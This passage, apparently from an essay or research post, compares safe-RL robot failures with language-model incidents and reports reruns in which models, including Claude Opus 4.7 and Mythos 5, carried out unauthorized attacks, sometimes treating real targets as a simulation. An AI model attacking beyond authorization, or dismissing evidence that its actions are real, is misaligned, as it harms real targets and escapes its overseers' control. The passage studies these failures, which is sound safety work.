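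But the best-supported explanation for robots' failures doesn't apply to language models. Policies trained with safe reinforcement learning often use their whole cost budget because that earns more reward. Developers don't train language models to use up a permitted number of break-ins. Language models also usually have no agreed cost function, so nobody can plot J_C against J_R to see which degrades first. We can't estimate the missing rates from the incidents, because Anthropic found them by searching a huge number of transcripts for harm.

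A language model can also use evidence that it has left the simulator, whereas a walking policy that never observes the robot's weight can't directly detect an extra 8 kg. Three models responded differently to such evidence. When Anthropic reran parts of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often. Mythos 5 called its surroundings a simulation despite considerable evidence against it, and making the evidence clearer had little effect until it was unambiguous. A third model stopped as soon as it recognized that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.
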